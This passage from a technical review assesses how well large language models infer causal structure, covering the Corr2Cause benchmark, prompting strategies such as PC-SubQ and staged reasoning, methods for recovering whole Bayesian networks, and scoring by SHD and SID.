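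Better prompts helped the models of 2023 only slightly. Jin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was an expert in causal inference, gave it two solved examples and asked it to think step by step. Its F1 score rose from 0.22 to 0.25, still below what always answering yes would score.

Training on the benchmark's more than 200,000 examples seemed to solve the problem. Jin and colleagues then made two changes to the test questions that should not matter. In one, they reworded the hypotheses, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects". In the other, they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

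| Model after training | Original test, F1 | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| GPT2-Large | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The trained models had evidently learned something besides how to reason from independences. Jin and colleagues found that they were probably using the wording of the hypotheses. Hypotheses about indirect causes use the phrase "a cause for", and most of them are invalid, so a model could reject them without reading the premise. Phrases containing particular letters, such as "for D but", also occurred mostly in invalid hypotheses. When the letters were changed, the F1 of the strongest model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, fell most on hypotheses about indirect causes. For one of the two kinds of indirect cause, it fell from 0.97 to 0.29.

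These results give the best support so far for one part of the case for varied tests. A score of 0.95 on a single set of questions looked like mastery, but trivial changes to the wording and the letters showed that it was not. The type of task and the number of variables, however, stayed the same.

### Breaking the algorithm into questions

One remedy is to lead the model through the PC algorithm. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) does this with eight fixed questions, a method called PC-SubQ. The first seven ask the model to build the skeleton, find the colliders and direct further links, and the eighth asks whether the hypothesis holds. Each question comes with solved examples, and the model usually sees the answer to an earlier question without the reasoning behind it.

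PC-SubQ gave the best F1 for all five models tested. Google's PaLM 2 gained the most, rising from 0.30 with solved examples and step-by-step reasoning to 0.64 with PC-SubQ. Its accuracy was 88.7%, only about four points higher than it would get by always answering no. Accuracy was close to 100% with two to four variables and fell with five and six. The near-perfect results are less impressive because the correct answer to every two-variable and four-variable item in the test set is no.

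Unlike in the earlier check, Sgouritsa and colleagues renamed the variables only in the solved examples and left the test questions unchanged. This did not lower the score. They also tried two items that GPT-4 had rewritten as everyday stories, and PaLM 2 got both right. In one, junk food and television each correlate with obesity but not with each other, and the hypothesis is that junk food affects obesity. PaLM 2 could have answered that from general knowledge, as Sgouritsa and colleagues acknowledge.

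The eight questions also leave out the algorithm's rule against loops, though they include the rule for directing links to avoid extra colliders. In item 590, only the rule against loops can direct the link between A and D, so a model that followed PC-SubQ perfectly would still get the item wrong.

### Reasoning models

In 2025, researchers began testing reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) first gave OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 a single prompt that summarised the PC algorithm. The models scored 0.66 and 0.65, more than twice GPT-4's score and about the same as PaLM 2's with eight separate questions.

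They then split the work into four prompts, one each for the skeleton, the colliders, the remaining directions (including the rule against loops) and the hypothesis. A small program checked the format of each answer and passed it on. This raised o3-mini's score to 0.84 and DeepSeek-R1's to 0.80. Average output per item also rose, from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to 11,000 for o3-mini and from 8,000 to 25,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

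Because each stage has its own answer, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar could see where the models went wrong:

| F1 at each stage | Skeleton | Colliders | Remaining directions | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller version | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

This is close to what Zhou and colleagues wanted from their three tasks. The stages follow the algorithm, get harder in the expected order and use the same variables, so their scores can be compared. The two larger models found links and colliders almost perfectly but had more trouble working out what followed from them. The comparison is not exact, because early mistakes carry forward and the last stage scores yes/no answers instead of parts of a graph, but it is much more informative than the skeleton and correlation scores in CausalBN-Bench.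 It also shows that a model can be very good at identifying colliders when it has the independences to work from.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one suggests why longer reasoning helps. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar took about 100 skeletons on which LLaMA 3.3 70B had made at least one mistake. The smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which is based on that model, got all of them right. It repeatedly rechecked individual links, taking an average of 66 small steps. LLaMA tended to keep a link unless the premise stated several independences for the same pair, although one is enough to remove it.

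### Writing the graph down

Another approach is to make the model write down its graph in a fixed format before it considers the hypothesis. *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) tests an early version of this approach, in which Qwen3-32B listed the variables and their links, then answered with that list in its context. Its F1 score rose from 0.33 to 0.48, mainly because it found nearly twice as many of the valid hypotheses.

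The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues uses a fuller record with separate entries for the links, the unlinked pairs, the colliders, the links with a definite direction and those without one. The last entry matters most for a question like the one about smoking and bronchitis, because it gives the model a place to write down that the data leave a direction open. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones:

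| Model | Study | F1 with one prompt | F1 with stages or a written graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Sgouritsa and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sun and colleagues, 2026 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Sun and colleagues, 2026 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Sun and colleagues, 2026 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
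| GPT-5.4-mini | Sun and colleagues, 2026 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The single prompts from 2025 and 2026 all explain the PC algorithm, whereas PaLM 2's contained only solved examples. Still, the trend is clear. Two of the three highest scores came from models with only about 30 billion parameters. The early finding that language models do little better than chance at this task no longer holds.

Renaming is also no longer a serious problem, at least for a model not specially trained on the benchmark. In a single run, Qwen3.5-27B with one prompt scored 0.73 on the original questions, 0.72 with new letters and 0.75 with reworded hypotheses. With a written graph, it scored 0.86, 0.83 and 0.84 on the same three sets.

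Sun and colleagues tested whether the graph itself caused the gain. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote its analysis as ordinary prose and then answered in a second step, its F1 fell to 0.68, below the score with a single prompt. In another test, they hid the premise and replaced the correct graph with one that reversed the right answer. The model changed its answer to match the new graph in 90% of 192 cases. When the premise was visible and contradicted the new graph, the model did so in only 28% of cases.

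When the prompt asked for a causal analysis without describing PC, the model's F1 dropped to 0.36, although it still wrote down a graph. High scores on Corr2Cause therefore show that a model can carry out a procedure someone has described. They are weaker evidence that it would use the procedure when a user only asks what a set of correlations means.

Most of the remaining mistakes came from building the graph. On 128 items, giving the model the correct graph raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%, and the whole gain came from six items for which it had produced no usable graph. In the 2025 results, by contrast, o3-mini lost the most accuracy at the final step.

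Each Corr2Cause premise also lists the independences, and they are all correct. With real data, such as 500 patient records, an analyst would have to estimate them, and some of the tests would give the wrong result. A language model that reaches 0.89 on the benchmark still does worse than the short program that wrote the answer key, which solves every item. The benchmark is useful for testing whether a model can identify which causal conclusions correlations support, but anyone who already had a correct list of independences would do better to run PC.

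### More than six variables

Corr2Cause stops at six variables, fewer than the eight in the Asia network. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, extend the benchmark to between 7 and 24 variables, with 1,000 questions for each size. The correct answer to all 18,000 questions is "no", so the extended benchmark cannot distinguish a model that reasons well from one that always answers "no", which would score 100%.

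Roy and Parbhoo also offer a mathematical argument that the usual ways of training and prompting must fail as graphs grow. It concerns two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, that look almost the same to the model. For an idealised model whose internal representations barely change during training, they prove that

score(right) − score(wrong) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the model's weights, κ limits the size of its representations, and δ measures how different the two answers look to it. They estimate that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² for d variables, so the largest possible gap shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

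The model can still answer correctly as the gap shrinks, because the right answer only has to score higher by any amount, and the formula never brings the limit to zero for a finite graph. Their main example is also mistaken, because it treats the chain V1 → V2 → V3 and the common cause V1 ← V2 → V3 as not Markov equivalent. They are equivalent, since both have the same skeleton and no colliders. No method could tell them apart from correlations, and in Corr2Cause the right response is to reject any hypothesis that holds in only one of them.

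Their proposed solution has the same problem. A program keeps a list of candidate graphs, asks the language model what changing one variable would do, such as whether setting V1 would change V3, and gives more weight to the graphs that agree with the reply. Nobody actually changes the variable, so the model has to answer from the same correlations, which cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs. The proof that the method finds the right graph assumes that the model answers these questions correctly more than half the time.

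Sun and colleagues provide better evidence on size, though only from small pilot tests with one run each. They gave Qwen3.5-27B questions about graphs with seven and eight variables, including some derived from Asia and from Alarm, a network for monitoring patients. The model was not shown the names of the networks or the variables.

| Source of the graphs | Variables | F1 with one prompt | F1 with a written graph |
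|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Alarm | 7 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Asia | 8 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

With one prompt, the model found only 9% to 18% of the valid hypotheses, but the last column shows that it could solve most of the seven-variable problems if it wrote down its intermediate results. The drop from its score of 0.77 on the original benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model reaches its limit at about six variables. As Zhou and colleagues would predict, the larger tests revealed a weakness that the smaller ones had partly hidden, but the model mostly had trouble keeping track of a long argument. The score on Asia may be lower because of the extra variable or the shape of the graph, and a single run on each set of graphs is not enough to tell which.

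## Recovering a whole network

Getting a whole causal graph right is harder than getting each pair of variables right separately. The graph should have arrows only for direct causes, and it can't contain two-way arrows or loops.

The rule against loops can exclude statements that are all reasonable on their own. Smoking causes bronchitis, bronchitis causes breathlessness, and breathlessness makes some people give up smoking. A doctor would accept all three, but a causal graph with a single node for smoking can include only two of them. The 56 yes/no questions about direct causes in Asia can be answered in 2⁵⁶ ways, and only about one in 92,000 of these gives a graph without loops.

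### Asking about every pair

The simplest method is to ask about each ordered pair and draw an arrow for every yes, which takes n(n − 1) questions for n variables. Offering three answers (A causes B, B causes A, or neither) halves the number of questions and prevents two-way arrows, but still allows longer loops.

The wording of the question often doesn't specify a direct link. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical version, in which the model reads descriptions of two variables and decides whether changing A changes B, changing B changes A, or there is no causal relationship. Correct answers then produce a false arrow wherever one variable causes another only indirectly.

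Even a perfect model would therefore score no higher than the F1 of 0.62 calculated earlier for Asia. In Child, a network of 20 variables about heart disease in newborns, it would draw 64 arrows, of which only 25 belong in the graph, for an F1 of 0.56.

### Working outwards from the root causes

Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed breadth-first search as a cheaper alternative. It works like this:

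1. The model reads descriptions of all the variables and picks the ones that nothing else on the list causes. In Asia, these are the visit and smoking. A program puts them in a queue.
2. The program takes the first variable in the queue and asks the model which variables it causes. The prompt includes all the arrows found so far, and the earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation.
3. The program adds each proposed arrow unless it would complete a loop. Any variable that has not come up before joins the end of the queue.
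4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

Since the program asks about each variable at most once, it needs no more than n + 1 questions. Jiralerspong and colleagues compared this with pairwise questions, using GPT-4 for both:

| Network | Method | Arrows drawn | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Every pair | 20 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Asia | Breadth-first | 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
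| Child | Every pair | 61 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Child | Breadth-first | 27 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Neuropathic pain | Breadth-first | 331 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The researchers did not test pairwise questions on the neuropathic pain network because its 221 variables would have required 24,310 queries. They tried four settings for the randomness of GPT-4's output and reported the best result for each method, so all the scores are slightly inflated.

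In Asia, GPT-4 found seven of the eight true edges with either method, and breadth-first search scored higher only because it avoided 13 false arrows. Perfect answers to the pairwise question would have earned an F1 of 0.62, not far above GPT-4's 0.50, so the question's wording was a bigger problem than GPT-4's medical knowledge. In Child, GPT-4 drew nearly as many arrows as a perfect model would have, but only ten of them were true edges. The question's wording can't explain the 15 true edges GPT-4 missed, because a perfect model answering the same question would have found all 25.

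### How one mistake becomes several

Mistakes in pairwise answers add up, but they don't affect each other. In breadth-first search, they spread.

If the model omits smoking from its list of root causes in Asia, the program queries it about the visit, then tuberculosis, "either disease", the X-ray and breathlessness, and stops. The program never queries the model about smoking, so it never reaches lung cancer or bronchitis. Even if every later answer is correct, that omission loses four of the eight edges.

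False arrows can cause further errors too. Suppose the model treats the X-ray as a root cause and lists "either disease" as its effect, perhaps because an abnormal X-ray is a sign of disease. When the program later prompts the model about "either disease", the model may correctly list the X-ray as an effect, but the program rejects this arrow because it would complete a loop. The check guarantees a graph without loops, but it keeps whichever arrow came first. The false arrow also appears in every later prompt as an established fact.

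Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, also criticize breadth-first search because it cannot correct an early mistake. They also asked about each variable's direct effects in a separate prompt, with nothing carried over from earlier answers. The results were again competitive on small networks and much worse on large ones, so spreading errors are not the only problem.

### One prompt for the whole graph

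The method that needs the fewest queries gives the model all the variables and asks for every arrow at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version PromptBN in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*. The prompt contains the name, description and distribution of each variable. The model must write the graph twice, once as a list of direct causes for each variable and once as a list of arrows. A program checks that the two lists match and that the graph has no loops, and it asks the model to try again if either check fails.

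This method needs only one question if the first attempt is valid, but the question is much harder. For 76 variables, the model has to consider 5,700 possible arrows in one answer. Babakov and colleagues found that even GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had trouble listing all the arrows in large graphs because their output length was limited. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over five valid graphs, so failed attempts did not lower the average.

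Keeping a graph valid is hard for some models even when they change only one arrow at a time. In *CauScientist*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two open models propose single changes to an existing graph. The proposals were invalid 61% of the time with Qwen3-14B and 40% of the time with the larger Qwen3-32B, for example because they created a loop or deleted an arrow that did not exist.

### Using the model in place of independence tests

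A language model can also replace the data in the PC algorithm. In *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery*, Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 questions of the form "is X independent of Y given Z?" They asked each question ten times and took a majority vote or ran a statistical test on the answers. PC then used the results to build the graph.

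This approach has an advantage for indirect causes. To ask "Is smoking independent of breathlessness, given lung cancer and bronchitis?" is to ask whether smoking has no direct link to breathlessness. Cohrs and colleagues argue that questions about only two variables overlook the variables in between.

The questions are hard, though, and most people would struggle with them too. For their smaller networks, Cohrs and colleagues asked every possible independence question, with X and Y in both orders. Asia has 1,792 such questions before counting the reversed versions. The last column of this table, calculated from the graphs, shows what a model would score by always answering "dependent":

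| Network | GPT-4, correct answers | Always "dependent" |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 70–73% | 74% |
| Earthquake | 79–88% | 74% |
| Asia | 73–76% | 63% |

The ranges cover the majority vote and two versions of the statistical test. GPT-4 had some success with Earthquake and Asia but none with Cancer. It scored 93–94% on Sachs, but only because nearly all the correct answers are "dependent", and it recognised few or none of the independences. Reversing X and Y should never change the answer, but GPT-4 gave the same answer both ways in 87% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 51%.

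Mistakes spread in PC as well, because one wrong answer of "independent" deletes a link permanently. Suppose PC tests a true link ten times and the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly each time. If its errors are unrelated, the link has only about a 60% chance of surviving. PC also uses these answers to find colliders, so a wrong deletion can reverse other arrows.

Cohrs and colleagues call the resulting graphs reasonable but, as Zhang and colleagues note, give no scores for them, so it is unclear whether PC with a language model recovers networks better than the other methods.

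### What each method costs

The table shows how many questions each method needs, including a variation that prompts the model for a small graph of every group of three variables and then merges the graphs.

| Method | 8 variables | 37 variables | 76 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ordered pair | 56 | 1,332 | 5,700 |
| Every pair once, with three answers | 28 | 666 | 2,850 |
| Every group of three | 56 | 7,770 | 70,300 |
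| Breadth-first search | up to 9 | up to 38 | up to 77 |
| One prompt, if the first answer is valid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PC, first round only, ten answers per question | 280 | 6,660 | 28,500 |

The first round of questions in PC is about whether each pair of variables is independent when no other variable is held fixed. The number of later questions depends on the earlier answers and grows exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has. Zhang and colleagues consider the method unsuitable even for medium-sized networks.

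A method that asks fewer questions does not necessarily use fewer tokens. Peng, Wu and colleagues ran breadth-first search with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 76 variables of Win95PTS. It used almost 3.0 million tokens, or about 39,000 per question if it asked all 77, because every prompt has to include the growing graph and conversation. Another method in their comparison, which asks about every pair of variables separately and adds statistical results to the prompt, also used about 3.0 million. Breadth-first search took under 11 minutes, however, compared with about seven hours for the other method.

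### Comparing methods on the same networks

Zhang and colleagues compared three of these methods on six networks from the bnlearn repository. The table shows the average SHD, where lower is better. PromptBN used OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Network | Variables | Every pair | Breadth-first | PromptBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Asia | 8 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Child | 20 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 21.6 |
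| Insurance | 27 | 37.6 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| Alarm | 37 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 41.8 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 551.0 | 243.0 | 76.8 |

They conclude that PromptBN is the most robust of the three, but on these networks that depends largely on Hailfinder, where pairwise questions gave the wrong result for more than a third of the 1,540 pairs. PromptBN was slightly worse than both alternatives on Cancer and Child, and breadth-first search was better on Alarm. (PromptBN also did best of the three on three more recent networks.)

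These SHD values are not directly comparable with those from most other studies because Zhang and colleagues converted each graph to its equivalence class before scoring it. Reversing an arrow therefore does not increase the SHD if observational data could not have determined the arrow's direction.

The choice of model can matter as much as the method. With PromptBN, all nine models tested had an SHD of 0 on Asia. On Alarm, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an SHD of 14.2, GPT-4o had 32.0 and the more advanced reasoning model o3-pro had 44.8. But on Hailfinder, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 71.8 compared with 54.4. General reasoning ability was a poor guide to which model would produce the best graph.

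Zhang and colleagues' second method, ReActBN, starts with PromptBN's graph and refines it using data. A program tries every valid change to a single arrow and scores each resulting graph on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. GPT-4.1 then picks one of the few best-scoring changes or stops. With 100 records, ReActBN lowered the SHD on Alarm from 41.8 to 35.4 but raised it on Insurance from 35.6 to 40.2 and on Asia from 0 to 6.4. With 250 records, the SHD on Asia was 1.0, so the smaller sample was probably misleading.

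### CausalGraphBench

Babakov and colleagues offer a broader comparison, with 35 graphs and the same background information for every method. Fourteen of the graphs come from public repositories and 21 from academic papers. They count a reversed arrow as two errors and divide the total by the number of true edges, so a score of 1 means one error per true edge. They used pairs and groups of three only on graphs with up to ten variables. On those graphs, GPT-4o had these results:

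| Method | False arrows per true edge | Missed edges per true edge | Total errors per true edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1.49 | 0.18 | 1.67 |
| Every group of three | 2.04 | 0.10 | 2.02 |
| Breadth-first | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| One prompt | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Asking for the whole graph at once eliminated about 60% of the errors that pairwise questions produced. On graphs with up to 50 variables, a single prompt again did better than breadth-first search, with 0.96 errors per true edge compared with 1.66.

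Babakov and colleagues tried three more elaborate methods with GPT-4o, but none was significantly better than a single prompt across all 35 graphs. They asked the model to review its own graph, combined the graphs of three simulated experts by majority vote, and trained the model on other graphs. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did benefit from the simulated experts, which reduced its errors on small graphs from 1.68 to 0.70 per true edge.

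Babakov and colleagues suggest that a model asked about only two or three variables "overthinks" the link between them and overlooks the rest of the graph. The number of false arrows fits this explanation, but the wording of the question could also produce them. Their pairwise method asks whether a causal relationship exists, and the correct answer is yes even when the cause is only indirect and should not get an arrow.

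GPT-4o missed about 18% of the true edges when asked about each pair of variables, but 39% when asked for the whole graph in one prompt. It therefore recognised many causal links in the pairwise questions that it left out of the whole graph. Pairwise questions find most of the true edges, but the model also accepts too many false ones. Breadth-first search missed 58%, perhaps because early omissions cut off parts of the graph.

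### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 include tests in which newer models work without data. Peng, Wu and colleagues used breadth-first search with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Peng, Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for the whole graph at once. The table shows F1, with SHD in brackets:

| Network | Variables | Claude Sonnet 4.6, breadth-first | Qwen3-32B, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) |
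| Asia | 8 | not tested | 0.92 (1.4) |
| Child | 20 | not tested | 0.52 (25.4) |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.73 (25) | not tested |
| Water | 32 | 0.52 (54) | not tested |
| Alarm | 37 | 0.49 (44) | 0.34 (61.8) |
| Barley | 48 | 0.28 (121) | not tested |
| Win95PTS | 76 | 0.23 (147) | not tested |

Qwen3-32B's F1 on Child is only slightly above the 0.46 that GPT-4 got with breadth-first search two years earlier. The smaller Qwen3-14B scored well below Qwen3-32B on Asia, with an F1 of 0.74, but slightly above it on Alarm, with 0.36.

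Claude scored low on Win95PTS because it both proposed wrong edges and missed real ones, with a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.20. The test used breadth-first search, which did poorly in Babakov and colleagues' comparison, so Claude could probably score higher with a better method.

The results of breadth-first search also vary unpredictably between models. Peng, Wu and colleagues tried it with six models, including GPT-5.2. On Barley, a network about growing malting barley without pesticides, the SHD ranged from 100 with the small Qwen3-8B to 459 with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The network has only 84 true edges, so DeepSeek must have added at least 375 false ones.

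### How much of the gap comes from the questions?

Much of the evidence for the second premise, that success on pairs does not imply success on a network, comes from researchers who built networks out of pairwise answers. Some of the failure to recover networks could therefore be due to this method.

Switching GPT-4 from pairwise questions to breadth-first search closed 86% of the gap between its F1 and a perfect score on Asia, but only 30% on Child. The switch changed several things at once, including the wording and whether the model could see the other variables, so the comparison does not show which of them helped. Asia is also a famous example, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that models have probably seen many such benchmarks in training.

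Better wording does not always prevent false arrows. Some models still drew arrows between most of the unlinked pairs when Kumar and colleagues offered three answers that explicitly referred to direct causes. Asking for the whole graph produces far fewer false arrows, but the model may then leave out true edges that it would have accepted in a pairwise question.

The premise therefore holds for networks of about 20 variables or more, where models made many mistakes with every method that has a published score. For networks as small as Asia, poor results on pairwise questions are weak evidence that a model can't recover the graph. This also applies to CausalBN-Bench, where a model that did badly on pairwise questions might have drawn a better graph from a single prompt.

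## How a recovered network is scored

A predicted graph can score well on one measure and very badly on another, especially when few of the possible edges exist. On Win95PTS, for example, answering "no" for every possible edge is 98% accurate but finds none of the 112 real edges.

### Always answering "no"

A program that always answered "no" would be 90.9% accurate on average across the 14 networks for which Zhou and colleagues report results, based on the edge counts in bnlearn's repository.

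The GPT models did worse than that. Zhou and colleagues tried two wordings of the question about direction, and the better one, "Does Var. A cause Var. B?", gave an average accuracy of 83.4%. The open models averaged 29.1%.

The GPT models had some ability to identify real edges, which is visible in their F1 scores but not in their accuracy. They averaged an F1 of 0.38, while always answering "no" scores zero and always answering "yes" would average 0.16.

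Structural Hamming distance (SHD) reverses the result again. The GPT models' answers to the same question had an average SHD of 178.5. A graph with no edges averages 47.1, because its SHD is the number of true edges that have to be added.

### Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with a blank page

Zhou and colleagues also compare GPT-4 Turbo with eight algorithms that work from data. They gave GPT-4 Turbo variable names, background knowledge and simulated records, the combination they considered best. The table gives the SHD for GPT-4 Turbo and five of the algorithms. HC (hill climbing) repeatedly makes the single change that most improves a score. MMHC narrows down the possible links before hill climbing. MIGA, a newer method, evolves a population of graphs.

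The "No edges" column is a calculation made here from bnlearn's edge counts and does not appear in the published comparison.

| Network | Variables | No edges | GPT-4 Turbo | HC | MMHC | PC | GES | MIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Survey | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
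| Sachs | 11 | 17 | 54 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| Child | 20 | 25 | 42 | 20 | 15 | 29 | 23 | 11 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 152 | 48 | 29 | 45 | 44 | 21 |
| Water | 32 | 66 | 70 | 56 | 55 | 68 | 63 | 47 |
| Mildew | 35 | 46 | 103 | 59 | 35 | 34 | 41 | 29 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 88 | 49 | 27 | 36 | 41 | 12 |
| Barley | 48 | 84 | 174 | 95 | 81 | 77 | 86 | 65 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 66 | 1,225 | 59 | 49 | 56 | 58 | 38 |
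| Hepar II | 70 | 123 | 1,286 | 101 | 92 | 117 | 104 | 79 |
| Win95PTS | 76 | 112 | 909 | 153 | 89 | 119 | 126 | 56 |

GPT-4 Turbo scores better than the empty graph only on Earthquake, a textbook example about a burglar alarm. It scores the same on Asia and Cancer and worse on the other eleven networks. Zhou and colleagues write that above 50 variables, models usually fail to reach 50% of the traditional algorithms' performance. The gap is much larger on Hailfinder, where GPT-4 Turbo made about 22 times as many errors as PC.

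Several of the traditional algorithms also do poorly by this standard. MMHC and MIGA beat the empty graph on all 14 networks, but PC and GES do so on only ten each and hill climbing on seven. All three lose to it on Win95PTS. LiNGAM, which is not in the table, loses to the empty graph on every network, but it isn't designed for categorical data like these. Beating LiNGAM, as GPT-4 Turbo does on nine networks, is therefore not much of an achievement.

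### Do models match classical methods on small networks?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo is comparable to classical algorithms on small networks. This is true for Earthquake, Asia and Cancer, three of the five smallest. On Survey, GPT-4 Turbo made at least twice as many errors as any of the four classical methods (HC, MMHC, PC and GES), and on Sachs more than three times as many. Across all five networks, it made 77 errors, compared with 24 to 37 for the classical methods and 39 for the empty graph.

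The three matches in the table don't show that GPT-4 Turbo matches classical methods on small networks in general. On Asia, GPT-4 Turbo and PC both have an SHD of 8, the same as a graph with no edges. On Cancer, GPT-4 Turbo, hill climbing and GES all have an SHD of 4, which is also the same as a graph with no edges. Of the three networks, GPT-4 Turbo does well only on Earthquake, which has just four edges.

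Newer models do better. In the tests by Peng, Wu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored better than the empty graph on Insurance, Water and, narrowly, Alarm, but worse on Barley and Win95PTS. Its SHD on Insurance is also lower than those of the four classical methods in the table, although the two studies may count errors differently.

### Why an empty graph is hard to beat

Counting conventions affect SHD. Under the usual definition, a reversed edge is one error, so the SHD can't be higher than the number of pairs. Sachs has 55 pairs, but in another of Zhou and colleagues' tables the average SHD on Sachs is 76. They must have counted the two directions separately there, which makes a reversed edge two errors, one for the wrong arrow and one for the missing arrow. Counted this way,

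SHD = (arrows drawn − correct arrows) + (true edges − correct arrows)

A predicted graph can beat the empty graph only if more than half of its arrows are correct, however many true edges it finds.

Beating the empty graph is a severe test. When Jiralerspong and colleagues asked GPT-4 about every pair in Asia, it drew 20 arrows, including seven of the eight true edges. Its SHD by this count is 14, worse than the empty graph's 8. A doctor who wanted a first draft would probably still prefer the 20 arrows, since deleting 13 of them is easier than starting from nothing. A model that loses to the empty graph has drawn mostly wrong arrows, but its graph can still be informative.

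GPT-4 Turbo's SHD on Hailfinder, a network with 66 edges, was 1,225. If Zhou and colleagues used the same formula in their comparison with the algorithms, GPT-4 Turbo drew between 1,159 and 1,291 arrows. At best, it would have drawn 1,291 and found every true edge, but only 5% of its arrows would be correct. With about 1,211 arrows, it would have done no better than placing them at random. We can't tell from the SHD alone which of these is closer to what happened.

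### Graphs that predict interventions

People often want a causal graph so they can predict what will happen if they change something. SHD counts all wrong edges equally, but some harm these predictions much more than others. Peters and Bühlmann proposed structural intervention distance (SID) to measure this harm.

To predict how forcing A to a value would affect B, their method finds A's direct causes in the predicted graph and adjusts for them:

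p(b | A forced to a) = Σ p(b | a, causes of A) · p(causes of A)

The sum runs over all combinations of values of those causes, and the probabilities come from the data. If the predicted graph has B as a direct cause of A, the prediction is instead that forcing A leaves B unchanged. SID counts the ordered pairs for which these predictions can be wrong, given data that fit the reference graph. It ranges from 0 to n(n − 1) for n variables, and lower is better.

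Take three variables from the chest clinic, where smoking causes both lung cancer and bronchitis. One predicted graph adds a false arrow from lung cancer to bronchitis. Another has no extra arrow but reverses a true one, so that lung cancer causes smoking. Both have an SHD of 1 under the usual definition. The table compares their predictions, using the 1988 probabilities:

| Forced change | Outcome | Truth | Extra arrow | Reversed arrow |
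|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone smokes | Lung cancer | 10% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Everyone smokes | Bronchitis | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone has lung cancer | Smoking | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| Everyone has lung cancer | Bronchitis | 45% | 45% | 57% |
| Everyone has bronchitis | Smoking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone has bronchitis | Lung cancer | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The graph with the extra arrow has an SID of 0. The arrow causes no wrong predictions because, in the data, lung cancer makes no difference to bronchitis once smoking is known. The graph with the reversed arrow gives three wrong predictions, so its SID is 3. Someone relying on it would expect an anti-smoking campaign to have no effect on lung cancer. They could not detect the mistake from observational data, because this graph and the true one are Markov equivalent.

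In a similar example with five variables from Peters and Bühlmann, one extra edge leaves the SID at 0, while one reversed edge raises it to 8 out of a possible 20.

The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. In one of their simulations, with 40 variables and 100 records, the results were:

| Method | Average SHD | Average SID |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 22.6 | 91 to 124 |
| GES | 45.4 | 59 to 66 |
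| Random graph | 377.9 | 119 |

PC and GES each have a range of SID scores because they leave some edges undirected. PC was the best of the methods tested by SHD and the worst by SID. An empty graph would have an average SHD of about 30, because the simulated networks had about 30 edges on average. GES did worse than that by SHD, yet its graphs were much better than PC's for predicting the effects of interventions.

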